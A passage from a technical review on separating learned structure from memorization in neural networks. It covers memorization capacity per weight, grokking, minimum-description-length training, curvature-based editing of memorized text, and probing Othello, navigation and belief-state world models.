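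Models with 1.3 billion weights trained this way averaged 43.3% on ten tests, compared with 42.8% for the best earlier method and 42.2% without data selection. These small gains show that the estimate is useful for choosing data, but not that the number of bits it gives is correct.

A second method, EpiGen, trains one network to generate training data for another, the learner. It rewards the first network when the learner's loss falls on a store of past training data. Since the learner has already trained on those data, it could also lower the loss by memorizing them, which would still produce a reward.

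*Compositional Objectives* examines a different substitute, proposed by Yanbo Zhang and Michael Levin in 2026, that needs only one batch of data and no loss curve. A fixed random network turns each input into a list of features, and a linear formula then predicts the trained network's internal activations from those features. The score depends on the formula's strength s<sub>j</sub> in each independent direction:

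$$S = \frac{1}{2} \sum_j \log_2 (1 + \eta\, s_j^2)$$

The constant η sets how finely the score distinguishes strengths. If η is 1 and the squared strengths add up to 8, the score is about 1.6 when one direction accounts for the whole total and 2.3 when two directions share it equally. The score is therefore higher when a network spreads information over many directions, whatever the information is about.

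*Compositional Objectives* proves this with three independent random signs, t, a and b. One network represents t and a, and another represents a and b. Both get the same score, but the second can only guess when asked about t. The score's formula uses a base-2 logarithm, but the score is not the length of any code for the network, and it does not separate rules from memorized examples.

Even a good estimate of total structure can favor the wrong data for a particular task. In *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, Li (2026) built two sets of artificial sequences, one with an elaborate background pattern and few clues to the answer the network would later have to give, and the other with a simpler background and many clues. Li's measure of structure ranked the first set higher in all three runs, but in two of them the second set led to more accurate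 answers when the background changed.

Li's measure was essentially the lowest loss the network reached on held-out data, and a lower loss counted as more structure. By that measure, a data set of all zeros would have the most structure, although its epiplexity is close to zero. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against estimates based on loss curves. The underlying objection still applies to them, however, because learning an elaborate background also adds to the area under the loss curve.

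## What do measurements show about structure and memorization in trained networks?

The easiest thing to measure is how much a network can memorize when there is nothing else to learn. Morris and colleagues count memorized bits by comparing the trained network with a reference model, which stands in for the process that generated the data. The unintended memorization of an example x is the number of bits the network saves on it compared with the reference:

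$$\text{mem}_U(x) \approx \max\left(0,\; \log \frac{1}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} - \log \frac{1}{p_{\text{net}}(x)}\right)$$

If the reference needs 100 bits to encode a sentence and the network needs 30, the network has memorized 70 bits of it.

Nobody knows the true reference for real text, so Morris and colleagues began with random data, where it is known exactly. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Since random data has no rule to learn, any saving below 704 bits must come from memorization.

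They trained transformers with about 100,000 to 20 million weights on larger and larger sets of these sequences. The number of memorized bits rose with the size of the set and then leveled off at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a network with a million weights can store about 5,100 of the sequences. Training with 32-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra bits were not used for memorization. The figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the weights that store the most.

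### Do other measurements agree?

Several later studies also find that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, but they disagree about the rate. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, used 100,000 random 100-bit strings and showed some far more often than others. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, gave networks short questions with random answers, so the networks had to store only the answers. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original network stays unchanged. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an older estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li, who used invented facts.

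| Source of the estimate | What the network stored | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.5 to 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented facts about people | about 2 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random token sequences, in an adapter for a 1.5-billion-weight model | 2.00 |
| Song and Ye | Random answers | about 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random strings of 100 bits | 0.5 to 1 |

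Part of the disagreement comes from the length of training. Allen-Zhu and Li found that networks stored 2 bits per weight when trained on each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when trained on it 100 times.

The counting rules also differ. Nguyen and colleagues credit a network with all 100 bits of a string once it predicts 90% of them correctly, and with none below that threshold. Correcting the other 10% could take another 47 bits. The adapter study also ignores partly learned sequences. In one run, training shortened the code for unseen random sequences from 1,068 to about 840 bits, because the adapter had learned the overall statistics of random tokens. But no training sequence fell below 704 bits, so the measured memorization was zero.

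Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute the proportionality itself. They trained one-layer transformers on 45 to 49,920 random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France), with extensive tuning of the training settings and up to 40,000 passes through the data. The width a network needed to memorize every fact grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They argue that the training in earlier studies was too brief, and the tuning too limited, to show this.

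But their count of weights leaves out the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for every entity and relation. In their experiments this table grows with the number of facts, so it may hold much of the information. At a fixed precision, total capacity in bits cannot grow faster than the total number of weights. The result is better evidence about how wide the layers must be than about how much the whole network can hold.

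Basareh and colleagues also found that networks could store more facts when the facts followed a rule. In a symmetric relation, for example, (A, r, B) implies (B, r, A), so a network that has learned the symmetry needs to store only half the facts. One would expect this from a two-part code.

Even training on random strings can teach a network something reusable. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the strings partway through training, the networks memorized the new strings faster than they had the first set. The largest one-layer network learned some of the new strings after seeing them once.

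To locate the stored strings, they took a network trained on one set and then the other, and restored its feedforward layers to their state before the switch. A transformer alternates these layers with attention layers, which combine information from different positions. The hybrid predicted the old strings better than chance, although the network had forgotten them. The feedforward layers had stored the strings, while the attention layers had learned a general way of presenting a sequence for storage. Some of the bits in a network can therefore describe how to memorize, rather than the data or the world.

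### What happens when the data exceed the capacity?

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with web text after removing duplicate passages. As a reference, they used either a network of the same size trained on all the text or a larger one that predicted the text best. Networks memorized small training sets. Their predictions on new text got worse as the amount of data approached their capacity, then improved quickly once the data exceeded it. Researchers call this pattern double descent. One explanation that Morris and colleagues offer is that a network without room for every passage has to share information between passages, which leads it to learn general patterns.

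They also gave networks the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether the networks could complete it. Networks trained on very small datasets completed every training passage. Those trained on the largest datasets completed training passages hardly more often than unseen passages, so generalization could account for nearly all their successes.

The measured memorization also fell when the data exceeded capacity, but this is harder to interpret. The formula counts memorization of a passage only if the network predicts it better than the reference does. A small network can therefore score zero on a passage whose details it partly remembers, because a large reference predicts the passage better. The decline shows that the network lost its advantage over the reference on the training data, but the network may still remember some of those data.

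### Does a network get simpler when it generalizes?

Sometimes a small network fits its training data early and starts to generalize only much later. This is called grokking, and it is a good test case because we know both solutions, a table of memorized answers and a general rule. Addition modulo 113, which keeps the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, has 12,769 possible input pairs. A table of answers for a fifth of them takes about 17,400 bits, while the rule fits in a line of code. If the network replaces the table with the rule, its description should get shorter.

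*Grokking as Compression* (2023) reports such a fall in three small tasks, using a complexity measure based on how far a network's function departs from a linear one. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, came closer to measuring description length. They rounded and simplified the weights as far as they could without changing the loss by more than a fixed amount, then compressed the result with bzip2.

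The networks' compressed size rose while they memorized and fell as they generalized. Networks trained without regularization (pressure toward simpler weights) stayed complex and never generalized.

The shape of the curve is more informative than the number of bits. Compressing the weights without simplifying them first gave an almost flat line, and rounding alone did not show the rise and fall in some cases. Even the best compressed sizes were too large to give a useful guarantee about performance on new data. The networks in the main experiment were also trained with a penalty on a form of complexity that the compression method exploits, so the penalty may directly cause some of the fall.

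Song and Ye tested whether networks with enough capacity to store the training answers always memorize them first. They trained networks on half of the questions in division modulo a prime number. For the prime 113, storing the training answers takes about 43,000 bits, or roughly 55,000 weights at the measured capacity per weight. Small networks with more weights than this often generalized at once instead of memorizing first.

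The delay began at about the network size where memorizing an equal amount of random data became as fast as learning to divide. Memorization time depended mainly on how much of the network's capacity the data would fill. According to the fitted curve, data that fill 10% of capacity take about 37 passes to memorize, and data that fill 50% take about 3,100. Larger networks memorize the same data faster, so they are more likely to memorize the table before learning the rule.

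For the largest primes tested, 197 and 199, no network size showed a delay in all ten runs. Comparing two-part code lengths shows which solution is shorter, but training may reach the longer solution first or never reach it.

### Training for the shortest description

A more direct approach is to train the network to minimize the total length of the two-part code. Lan, Geyer and colleagues did this in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) for tasks that included addition and simple formal languages, such as the set of strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A network has to count to predict where such a string ends.

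Many of the resulting networks were perfectly accurate and small enough to understand completely. Lan, Geyer and colleagues could therefore prove that the networks are correct for inputs of any length, which no test on held-out data can establish. These networks are the clearest examples of a short description that also models the process behind the data.

Ordinary training goals do not favor the same solutions as minimizing description length. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) studied one formal language for which they knew a perfect network. That network was not an optimum of the usual loss, even with common penalties on large weights, but it was an optimum when they minimized description length.

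Penalizing large weights can push a network away from the shortest description, because a weight's size is a poor measure of its description length. A weight of 4 takes fewer bits to write down than 0.7183 but gets a larger penalty.

The best network is hard to find. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the 2021 method failed on Dyck-2, the language of correctly nested brackets of two kinds, because its search was limited. For large language models, there is also no known perfect solution to compare against.

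### How much of text, chess and images is structure?

Finzi and colleagues estimated the split for natural data (web text, records of chess games and small grayscale pictures), using the method that replays a network's training with a teacher. They trained networks with up to 160 million weights, with a budget of 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations.

Text had the most structure, followed by chess and then images, but in all three the model part was a tiny fraction of the total information. Images had the most information overall, and over 99% of it was random for these networks. Most of those bits specify the exact shade of each pixel. A network that recognizes a ship still needs many bits to describe every small variation in the water.

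Finzi and colleagues give the amount of data this split describes as one billion tokens in their chart's caption but five billion in the main text. Their description of the set-up supports the larger figure, since they specify five billion test tokens for chess and say that the text and image experiments otherwise used the same settings. The difference matters because the model part usually grows more slowly than the data, so structure tends to make up a smaller share of a larger data set.

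They also extrapolated to a trillion tokens using published measurements of how loss falls with more data and larger networks. In the limit of large compute, their formula gives about 90 billion bits of structure for text, or 3% of the total. For 32-by-32-pixel images, it gives about 5 billion bits, or 0.2%.

These extrapolations use the area under the loss curve, which tends to give much higher values than the teacher method. They also depend on the encoding of the data. If a learned code replaces groups of pixels with single symbols, the same formula gives about 14 billion bits for a trillion image tokens. Finzi and colleagues suggest that such a code lets the network concentrate on larger features of the picture. The small share of structure in images therefore comes partly from training networks to predict individual pixels.

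### Frequent patterns before rare facts

*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* interprets language models through Kolmogorov's structure function, treating network size as the limit on model complexity and log loss as the residual part. A small model should first store grammar, which helps with almost every sentence. A larger model should add common facts, then rarer ones, and finally noise, such as the particular wording someone used to state a fact. Facts that do not fit stay in the residual part.

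The accompanying experiment trained networks of increasing size on invented facts about people, some of whom appeared much more often than others. When the facts were divided into four groups by frequency, the smallest networks improved only on the most frequent group, and larger ones gradually learned the rarer groups. Each network had a frequency below which it failed to learn facts and gave made-up answers, even if those facts had appeared many times in training.

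The theory also predicts that grammar takes less data to learn. With N training sentences, the avoidable loss per sentence is at most about

$$\frac{C_{\text{facts}}}{N^{1-\alpha}} + \frac{C_{\text{grammar}}}{N}$$

where α, between 0 and 1, reflects how quickly new facts keep appearing. If α is 0.5, a hundred times more data reduces the bound on the grammar term to a hundredth but the bound on the facts term only to a tenth.

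The experiment's results fit the theory well, but the invented facts were of similar kinds and probably took similar amounts of space to store. Ranking them by frequency is then almost the same as ranking them by bits saved per bit stored. In real text the two rankings can differ, because a rare fact may take little space to store if it follows closely from something the network has already learned. The experiment also measured complexity by the number of weights, so its curves have the expected shape of a structure function but do not give the length of any model part.

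### Can one remove the memorized part?

If a network stored rules and memorized examples in different weights, one could delete the examples and see what remained. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to do this by measuring how sharply the loss curves upward as the weights move in a given direction.

For a single memorized example, some directions are very sharp, since a small change along them stops the network from reproducing it. But different memorized examples depend on different directions. If a direction has a curvature of 100 for one example in a thousand and zero for the rest, its average curvature is only 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every example has an average of 1. Removing the directions with low average curvature should therefore remove memorized examples and keep mechanisms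 that many examples share.

The method worked well on an image classifier trained with random labels for 10% of its images. After the edit, the classifier reproduced 3.5% of the random labels, down from 81.6%, and gave the true label for 66.5% of those images, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

Merullo and colleagues then edited three layers of OLMo-2, a language model with seven billion weights. Before the edit, it could recite nearly all of a set of memorized passages from its training data. Afterward it could recite 3.4% of them, and 16.1% of a separate set of historical quotations. Its other abilities suffered to different degrees:

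| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95 to 106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93 to 99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74 to 86% |
| Mathematics | 66 to 74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3 to 16% |

The damage to mathematics shows that the edit did not separate rules from memories. In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model had memorized its sums or does arithmetic with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. The loss on ordinary text also rose by about 0.26 bits per token, so the deleted directions had been useful for more than reciting memorized text.

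Measuring curvature may not be essential for reducing recitation in language models. A simpler edit, which removes the weakest components of the weight tables without measuring curvature, reduced recitation almost as much, to 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations. Merullo and colleagues do not claim that either edit erases memories completely, since further training may bring them back.

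Accuracy on facts hardly changed for relations that come up often, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for the rarest, such as a company's chief executive. The frequency ranking is approximate because it came from a related model with different training data. By this method, rare facts look like memorized noise and common facts look like general knowledge.

### Is a rare fact structure or noise?

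A fact belongs in the model part only if it saves more bits than it takes to store. A fact that takes 50 bits to store and saves 10 each time it comes up therefore counts as structure only if it comes up at least six times. If it comes up less often, it belongs in the residual part with the noise.

Now suppose a body of text contains many such facts, and the fact of rank r comes up 1,000,000/r times. About 200,000 facts come up more than five times, and together they add 10 million bits to the model part. In a sample ten times as large, about two million facts pass that threshold and add 100 million bits. The additional 1.8 million facts now count as structure instead of noise, although the world is the same.

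The learner's capacity also limits which facts it can store. At 3.6 bits per weight, a network with a million weights has room for only 72,000 of these facts. If it stores the most useful ones, it leaves out every fact that comes up fewer than about 14 times, even though storing many of those would shorten the total description. A similar threshold appeared in the experiment with invented people.

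Epiplexity averages over new data sets from the same source, so it uses the expected number of occurrences instead of the actual number. A fact that happened to occur only twice may then qualify, but the break-even point stays the same.

Morris and colleagues separate structure from memorization differently, and a rare fact can count as either. Suppose the trained network needs 1 bit to predict the fact in a sentence. If the reference model has not learned the fact and needs 11 bits, the network has 10 bits of unintended memorization. The same network has none when compared with a larger reference model that has learned the fact.

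Whether a claim is true doesn't affect whether it counts as structure. If a popular myth takes 50 bits to store and saves 10,000 bits over a thousand occurrences, a good model of the text should include it. The myth is false, but it is a regularity in what people write.

Copied text can also belong in the model part because it repeats, even if it follows no rule. If a random 704-bit sequence appears ten times, encoding each copy separately takes 7,040 bits. Storing it once and using a 20-bit reference for each copy takes about 900. Memorizing a famous quotation can be good compression for the same reason.

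The model part therefore contains whatever saves more bits in describing a particular body of data than it takes to store. General rules of the world usually qualify, because they apply to a large share of the examples. Particular facts qualify only if people mention them often enough, whether or not they are true. Facts can also take up far more space than rules. A network that had learned the 10,000-bit rules of Othello along with 200,000 facts of 50 bits each would have a model part of about 10 million bits, and the rules would make up 0.1% of it. Measuring the length of the model part to within 1% would not reveal whether it contained the rules.

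## Do probing results agree with the split?

The length of a model part does not show what the model is about. In probing, by contrast, a researcher first chooses a variable that a world model would need, such as the contents of each square on an Othello board, and then looks for it in the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute from the input.

### How can one read a board from a network?

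A probe is a small model that learns to read the chosen variable from the activations. In the Othello networks that Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) probed in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, each layer produces 512 numbers after every move. To train a linear probe, one runs the network on many games without changing its weights and pairs each list of activations, *a*, with the true board. For each square q and each possible content c, the probe computes a score

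$$s_{q,c} = w_{q,c} \cdot a + b_{q,c}$$

and predicts the content with the highest score. Training adjusts only the probe's own numbers, w and b. With 64 squares and three possible contents (two kinds of disc, or empty), there are 98,496 of them. The test is how well the probe does on games it has not seen.

Even a perfect probe doesn't show whether the network uses the board. An intervention can test this by changing the activations until the probe decodes a board with, say, one disc flipped, then running the rest of the network. If the network predicts the moves that would be legal on the altered board, its predictions depend on the board information the probe decodes.

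### The board in Othello networks

Li and colleagues did both experiments in 2022 with a transformer trained only on lists of moves. Their interventions changed the transformer's predictions to match the altered boards in at least some situations. Linear probes read the board less accurately than nonlinear ones, so the network seemed to store it in a complicated form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes had failed because of the labels. A linear probe worked once they labeled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for a disc of the opponent, and let p be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when the product mp is +1. No weighted sum of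 m and p always has the same sign as their product, so a linear probe cannot read the color even if m and p can each be read linearly from the activations, whereas a nonlinear probe can compute the product.

The result also holds in other networks. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu found that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer transformer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and found that the models learned very similar features of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the earlier work as showing that the network first updates its representation of the board and then works out the legal moves from it.

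However, a network can represent the board without compact rules for updating it. Vafa and colleagues cite 2024 work that found "bags of heuristics" in an Othello network, meaning many local rules instead of one coherent model. One rule might apply only when a player has just moved on a particular square and the next two squares in a row are occupied.

This matters little for the split. The board allows 960 combinations of playable square, direction and number of captured discs. A short program covers them all with one loop, while a bag of heuristics might need a separate rule for each. If all 960 rules are right, the heuristics make the same predictions as the program, so the two count as the same model. Only missing rules add bits, and if 40 were missing, listing them would take about 240 bits, which is small compared with the 10,000 bits assumed for the rules of the game.

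### Could the probe be doing the work?

A powerful probe can learn the task itself. In the extreme case, the probe could be an Othello program that rebuilds the board from the list of moves, and it would score 100% on a network that only copied its input.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, a control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe that learns them must be memorizing. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In the language model ELMo, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second but much less selective, so their higher accuracy may not mean that the first layer represents parts of speech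 better.

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov went further in 2020 and scored probes by description length. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the activations *a*, but only the sender has the labels *y*. The sender can transmit a probe and then whatever the probe leaves uncertain:

$$L(y \mid a) = L(\text{probe}) + \sum_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{\text{probe}}(y_i \mid a_i)}$$

This is a two-part code for the labels, with the probe as the model part and its remaining uncertainty as the residual part. Voita and Titov also used a prequential code, in which the probe is trained on the labels sent so far. The two codes gave results that agreed and were more stable than accuracy.

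A hypothetical example shows what the score adds. Suppose we have 100,000 labels for one square, whose three possible contents are equally likely. Without the activations, encoding the labels takes about 158,000 bits.

| Case | Probe | Remaining uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board easy to read, 98% accuracy | 2,000 bits | 16,000 bits | 18,000 bits |
| Board hard to read, 98% accuracy | 60,000 bits | 16,000 bits | 76,000 bits |
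| Random labels, 100% accuracy | about 158,000 bits | 0 bits | about 158,000 bits |

The code needs no separate control task, because memorizing random labels makes it longer. But the model part of the code describes the probe, not the network, so a short code shows that the board is easy to read from the network, whatever else the network has stored.

### A definition built on probes

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model in terms of probing. They say a network contains one if a simple function, from a class chosen beforehand, maps its activations to a simplified description of the world. They add conditions to exclude trivial cases.

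A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can read it from the input. Counts of how often words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of some geography, so finding a map inside a language model does not show that the network built it. A similar problem arises in physics. Floris Takens proved that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive measurements of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct the state of a system with n dimensions.

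A world model is *emergent* if no simple function can read it from the output either. Finding sentiment inside a network is unsurprising, for example, if the network's task is to report the sentiment of a review. A world model is *causal* if interventions on it change the output as expected, and *local* if it works only for some inputs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that local models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

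One could also express the "learned" condition in bits by encoding the labels once from the input and once from the activations. The difference in length would show how much easier the network has made the variable to read. The definition comes close to the correspondence condition for a world model, but it leaves out minimality because it doesn't limit what else the network contains.

### Do equal positions get equal treatment?

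Some tests don't require access to the activations. If two move sequences lead to the same Othello position, a network that models the game should accept the same continuations after both. It should also identify the continuations that are legal after only one of two sequences when they lead to different positions.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns these requirements into scores for compression and distinction, which correspond closely to minimality and sufficiency. A sufficient summary of the past keeps every difference that matters for the future, and a minimal one keeps no other differences.

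A test that checks one move at a time is much too easy to pass. Suppose a version of Connect Four has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, would propose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

For a more realistic test, they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. In the last column, detours give each proposed turn a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal one.

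| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest routes with varied street lengths | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

A probe could read the current intersection almost perfectly from the activations of the network trained on random walks, yet half the time the network treated two routes to the same state differently. Its activations evidently encoded something about the route as well as the intersection, and a probe trained only to predict the intersection can't detect that extra information.

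The compression score gives a pair of routes zero if the network accepts even one continuation after one route and rejects it after the other, so small errors can lower the score a lot. But small errors do not explain everything. The map that Vafa, Chen and colleagues reconstructed from this network's routes had streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random errors added at the network's error rate, was much closer to the real one.

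They also tested the two Othello networks from the 2022 study. The network trained on synthetic games did well on compression and distinction, while the one trained on championship games did badly on both. The older tests, including probes, had shown little difference between the two networks.

### Causal states

Merging pasts that have the same future also gives a minimal sufficient statistic for a random process. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, call the merged classes causal states. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state if

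$$P(\text{future} \mid h) = P(\text{future} \mid h')$$

for every possible future. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the causal states predict as well as the whole past does, that no equally good summary is simpler, and that they are the only summary with both properties. The measure of simplicity is the entropy of the states, called statistical complexity:

$$C_\mu = \sum_\sigma P(\sigma)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{P(\sigma)}$$

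Statistical complexity measures the memory a predictor needs, not the length of its rules. The noisy pattern has three causal states, one for each position in 011, so its statistical complexity is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, while its model part takes about 30 bits. In Othello with random legal moves, the causal state is the current position, and the number of bits needed to store a position has no fixed relation to the number needed to state the rules.

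Causal states are defined for a process with known probabilities, whereas algorithmic statistics deals with a single string. Shalizi and Crutchfield regard this as an advantage of causal states. They object to Kolmogorov complexity and sophistication partly because both require reproducing the data exactly.

### The geometry of beliefs

A predictor often cannot tell which state a process is in, so it has to keep a probability for each one. Suppose a process repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts with no information gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. After a 1, the random bit comes next with probability 2/3 and the 0 with probability 1/3. After a further 1, the observer knows that the next bit is 0. In general, if η is the list of probabilities and T<sup>(x)</sup> is the table of chances of moving between states while emitting x, the new list is

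$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where multiplying by **1** adds up the entries.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for these lists, called belief states, in small transformers. One of their processes has three hidden states, and its possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear map from the network's 64 activations reproduced the fractal, which became clearer during training. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the map to only 20% of the inputs, but disappeared when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

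Another process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit but different probabilities for later ones. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between belief states (R² of 0.95) much better than they matched the distances between next-bit predictions (R² of 0.31). The network had therefore kept information that it needed only for later predictions, as a sufficient statistic has to do.

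In this case, the beliefs could be read only from all the layers combined, which also gives a probe more parameters to fit. Shai, Marzen and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. A linear probe can therefore fail to find the beliefs in a network that predicts as well as possible.

A rich geometry does not imply a long model part either. The fractal contains infinitely many belief states, but the three-state process and the update formula generate all of them, so a learner with enough time to apply the formula needs only a short program.

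### Several parts at once

A later paper, *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), tests whether networks divide a world into parts. It combines five hidden processes into a single stream of symbols. A joint belief about all five varies in 3<sup>5</sup> − 1 = 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. Trained transformers used about ten dimensions, even when they had room for all 242.

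When the processes were not quite independent, representing beliefs about each one separately lost some accuracy. The networks still learned this separate representation early in training and added dimensions later. This resembles a move along a structure function, from a simple model that captures most of the regularity to a larger one that captures the rest. But the experiment counted dimensions, which have no fixed length in bits.

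*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to two processes that respond to each other. Linear probes recovered the beliefs about each process with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing the belief about one process with the belief from a different sequence moved the predictions about 98% of the way to what the theory required, although this steering worked less well for some other processes.

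They also prove that any joint sequence of two signals can be described as two agents in a feedback loop. So finding separate beliefs in a network shows that it uses an economical description of the data, but does not prove that two agents produced the data.

### Right state, wrong dynamics

A probe for the current state does not test whether the network knows how the state changes. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, require both. If z is the network's internal state, *a* an action and f̂ the network's rule for the next state, then a faithful model must satisfy

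$$\hat f(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}$$

and z must also determine the true state of the environment.

They illustrate the gap with a simulated pole balanced on a cart. The model's internal state was exactly the true state, but they added noise to its transitions. Probes had an R² of 1 at every noise level, but planning with the model got worse as the noise increased.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then tested three current designs, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on three simple control tasks. None solved the tasks by modeling the dynamics faithfully. TD-MPC2 often scored well anyway, because its learned controller made up for errors in its dynamics model. When they removed the controller and planned with the dynamics model alone, the versions trained from images on pole balancing and pendulum control lost most of their reward.

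A two-part code could detect this failure if it covered the model's predictions of later states. Noisy transitions make those predictions worse and lengthen the residual part. A code for the current state alone would miss the failure, as the probes did.

### Do networks use the world model on new tasks?

Vafa and colleagues argued in 2025 that a network's world model can be inferred from how it generalizes from a little new data. They gave every Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on a small sample. A network that relies on the board should predict the same label for any two games that reach the same position, and should often predict different labels for different positions.

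On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards the same way and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had not made the network rely more on the board. The trained network tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. Similarly, networks trained further to output the whole board often got the board wrong but the legal moves right.

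These results are compatible with the successful board probes, because a probe trained on many games can find a variable that the network does not rely on when it learns something new from a few examples.

Vafa and colleagues also used further training to obtain the five false laws of gravitation. In their reply, Liu and colleagues measured how much harm the 7,000 bins per coordinate had done. In the original network, the best linear reading of a coordinate from the bins' representations had an R² of only 0.86, which is too rough for computing distances. In smaller experiments, the error in this reading followed

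$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}$$

for V bins and D training tokens. By this formula, eight times as many bins require about 11 times as much data for an equally good map.

In their own experiments, the network given only two past positions encoded the force with an R² of about 0.999, but the ellipse-fitting network still reached about 0.9. Force and ellipse are closely related, so a fairly high probe score is weak evidence about which description a network uses.

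Even the score of 0.999 needs some care. For a short time step Δt, the acceleration is roughly

$$\frac{r_{\text{next}} - 2\,r_{\text{now}} + r_{\text{previous}}}{(\Delta t)^2}$$

A linear probe that can read the two input positions and the predicted one can combine them in this way, whatever calculation the network used. This would explain why the probe found the two components of the force, but not why it also found the force's total size, which is not a weighted sum of positions.

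### Chess with the board first

Finzi and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that connect epiplexity, the structure available to a learner with limited computing power, to a possible world model. They trained networks on chess games written in two orders. In one, the moves came before the final board. In the other, the board came first, so the network had to predict which moves had led to it.

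Putting the board first raised the epiplexity. After further training, the board-first network was also better than the other at evaluating positions and about as good at chess puzzles. Finzi and colleagues suggest that reasoning backward from the board requires a richer representation of the position.

That is plausible, but no probe tested it. The extra structure could also concern typical sequences of moves, and the board-first network had more practice at using a written board to predict something else. A more informative test would compare how many bits it takes to read features that are written in neither the input nor the output, such as which pieces are under attack. A simple probe for the pieces on each square would not help much, because the board is already in the input.

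### Where could the two methods disagree?

Suppose a network stores 20 million Othello games together with the board after every move. A probe trained and tested on those games would recover the board perfectly. The split would reveal this memorization because the model part would exceed three billion bits. Testing the probe on new games would also reveal it, because the network has no stored boards for them.

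A probe can also succeed on an untrained network. If the input already contains the variable in a simple form, the network's activations may preserve it. That network's model part is only its architecture and the seed for its random weights.

The opposite disagreement arises when the researcher looks for the wrong variable. A network that predicts the cellular automaton rule 54 with a catalog of gliders could have a large model part even though a probe for the eight-bit update rule finds nothing. A probe for gliders might succeed, but the researcher has to think of gliders first. Liu and colleagues list this need to guess the variable as a limitation of their probes. The split does not require such a guess, but it also cannot show that the structure consists of gliders.

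Probes have the advantage when the structure of interest is small, such as the rules of Othello in a network that also stores many facts. If the network lost the rules, the length of the model part would hardly change, but a board probe would probably detect the loss.

Both methods can also miss the same fault, such as the 20-bit ban on corner moves. A network with that ban still tracks the board correctly, so a board probe succeeds. Finding the ban requires giving the network a position where a corner move is legal and checking the probability it assigns to that move.
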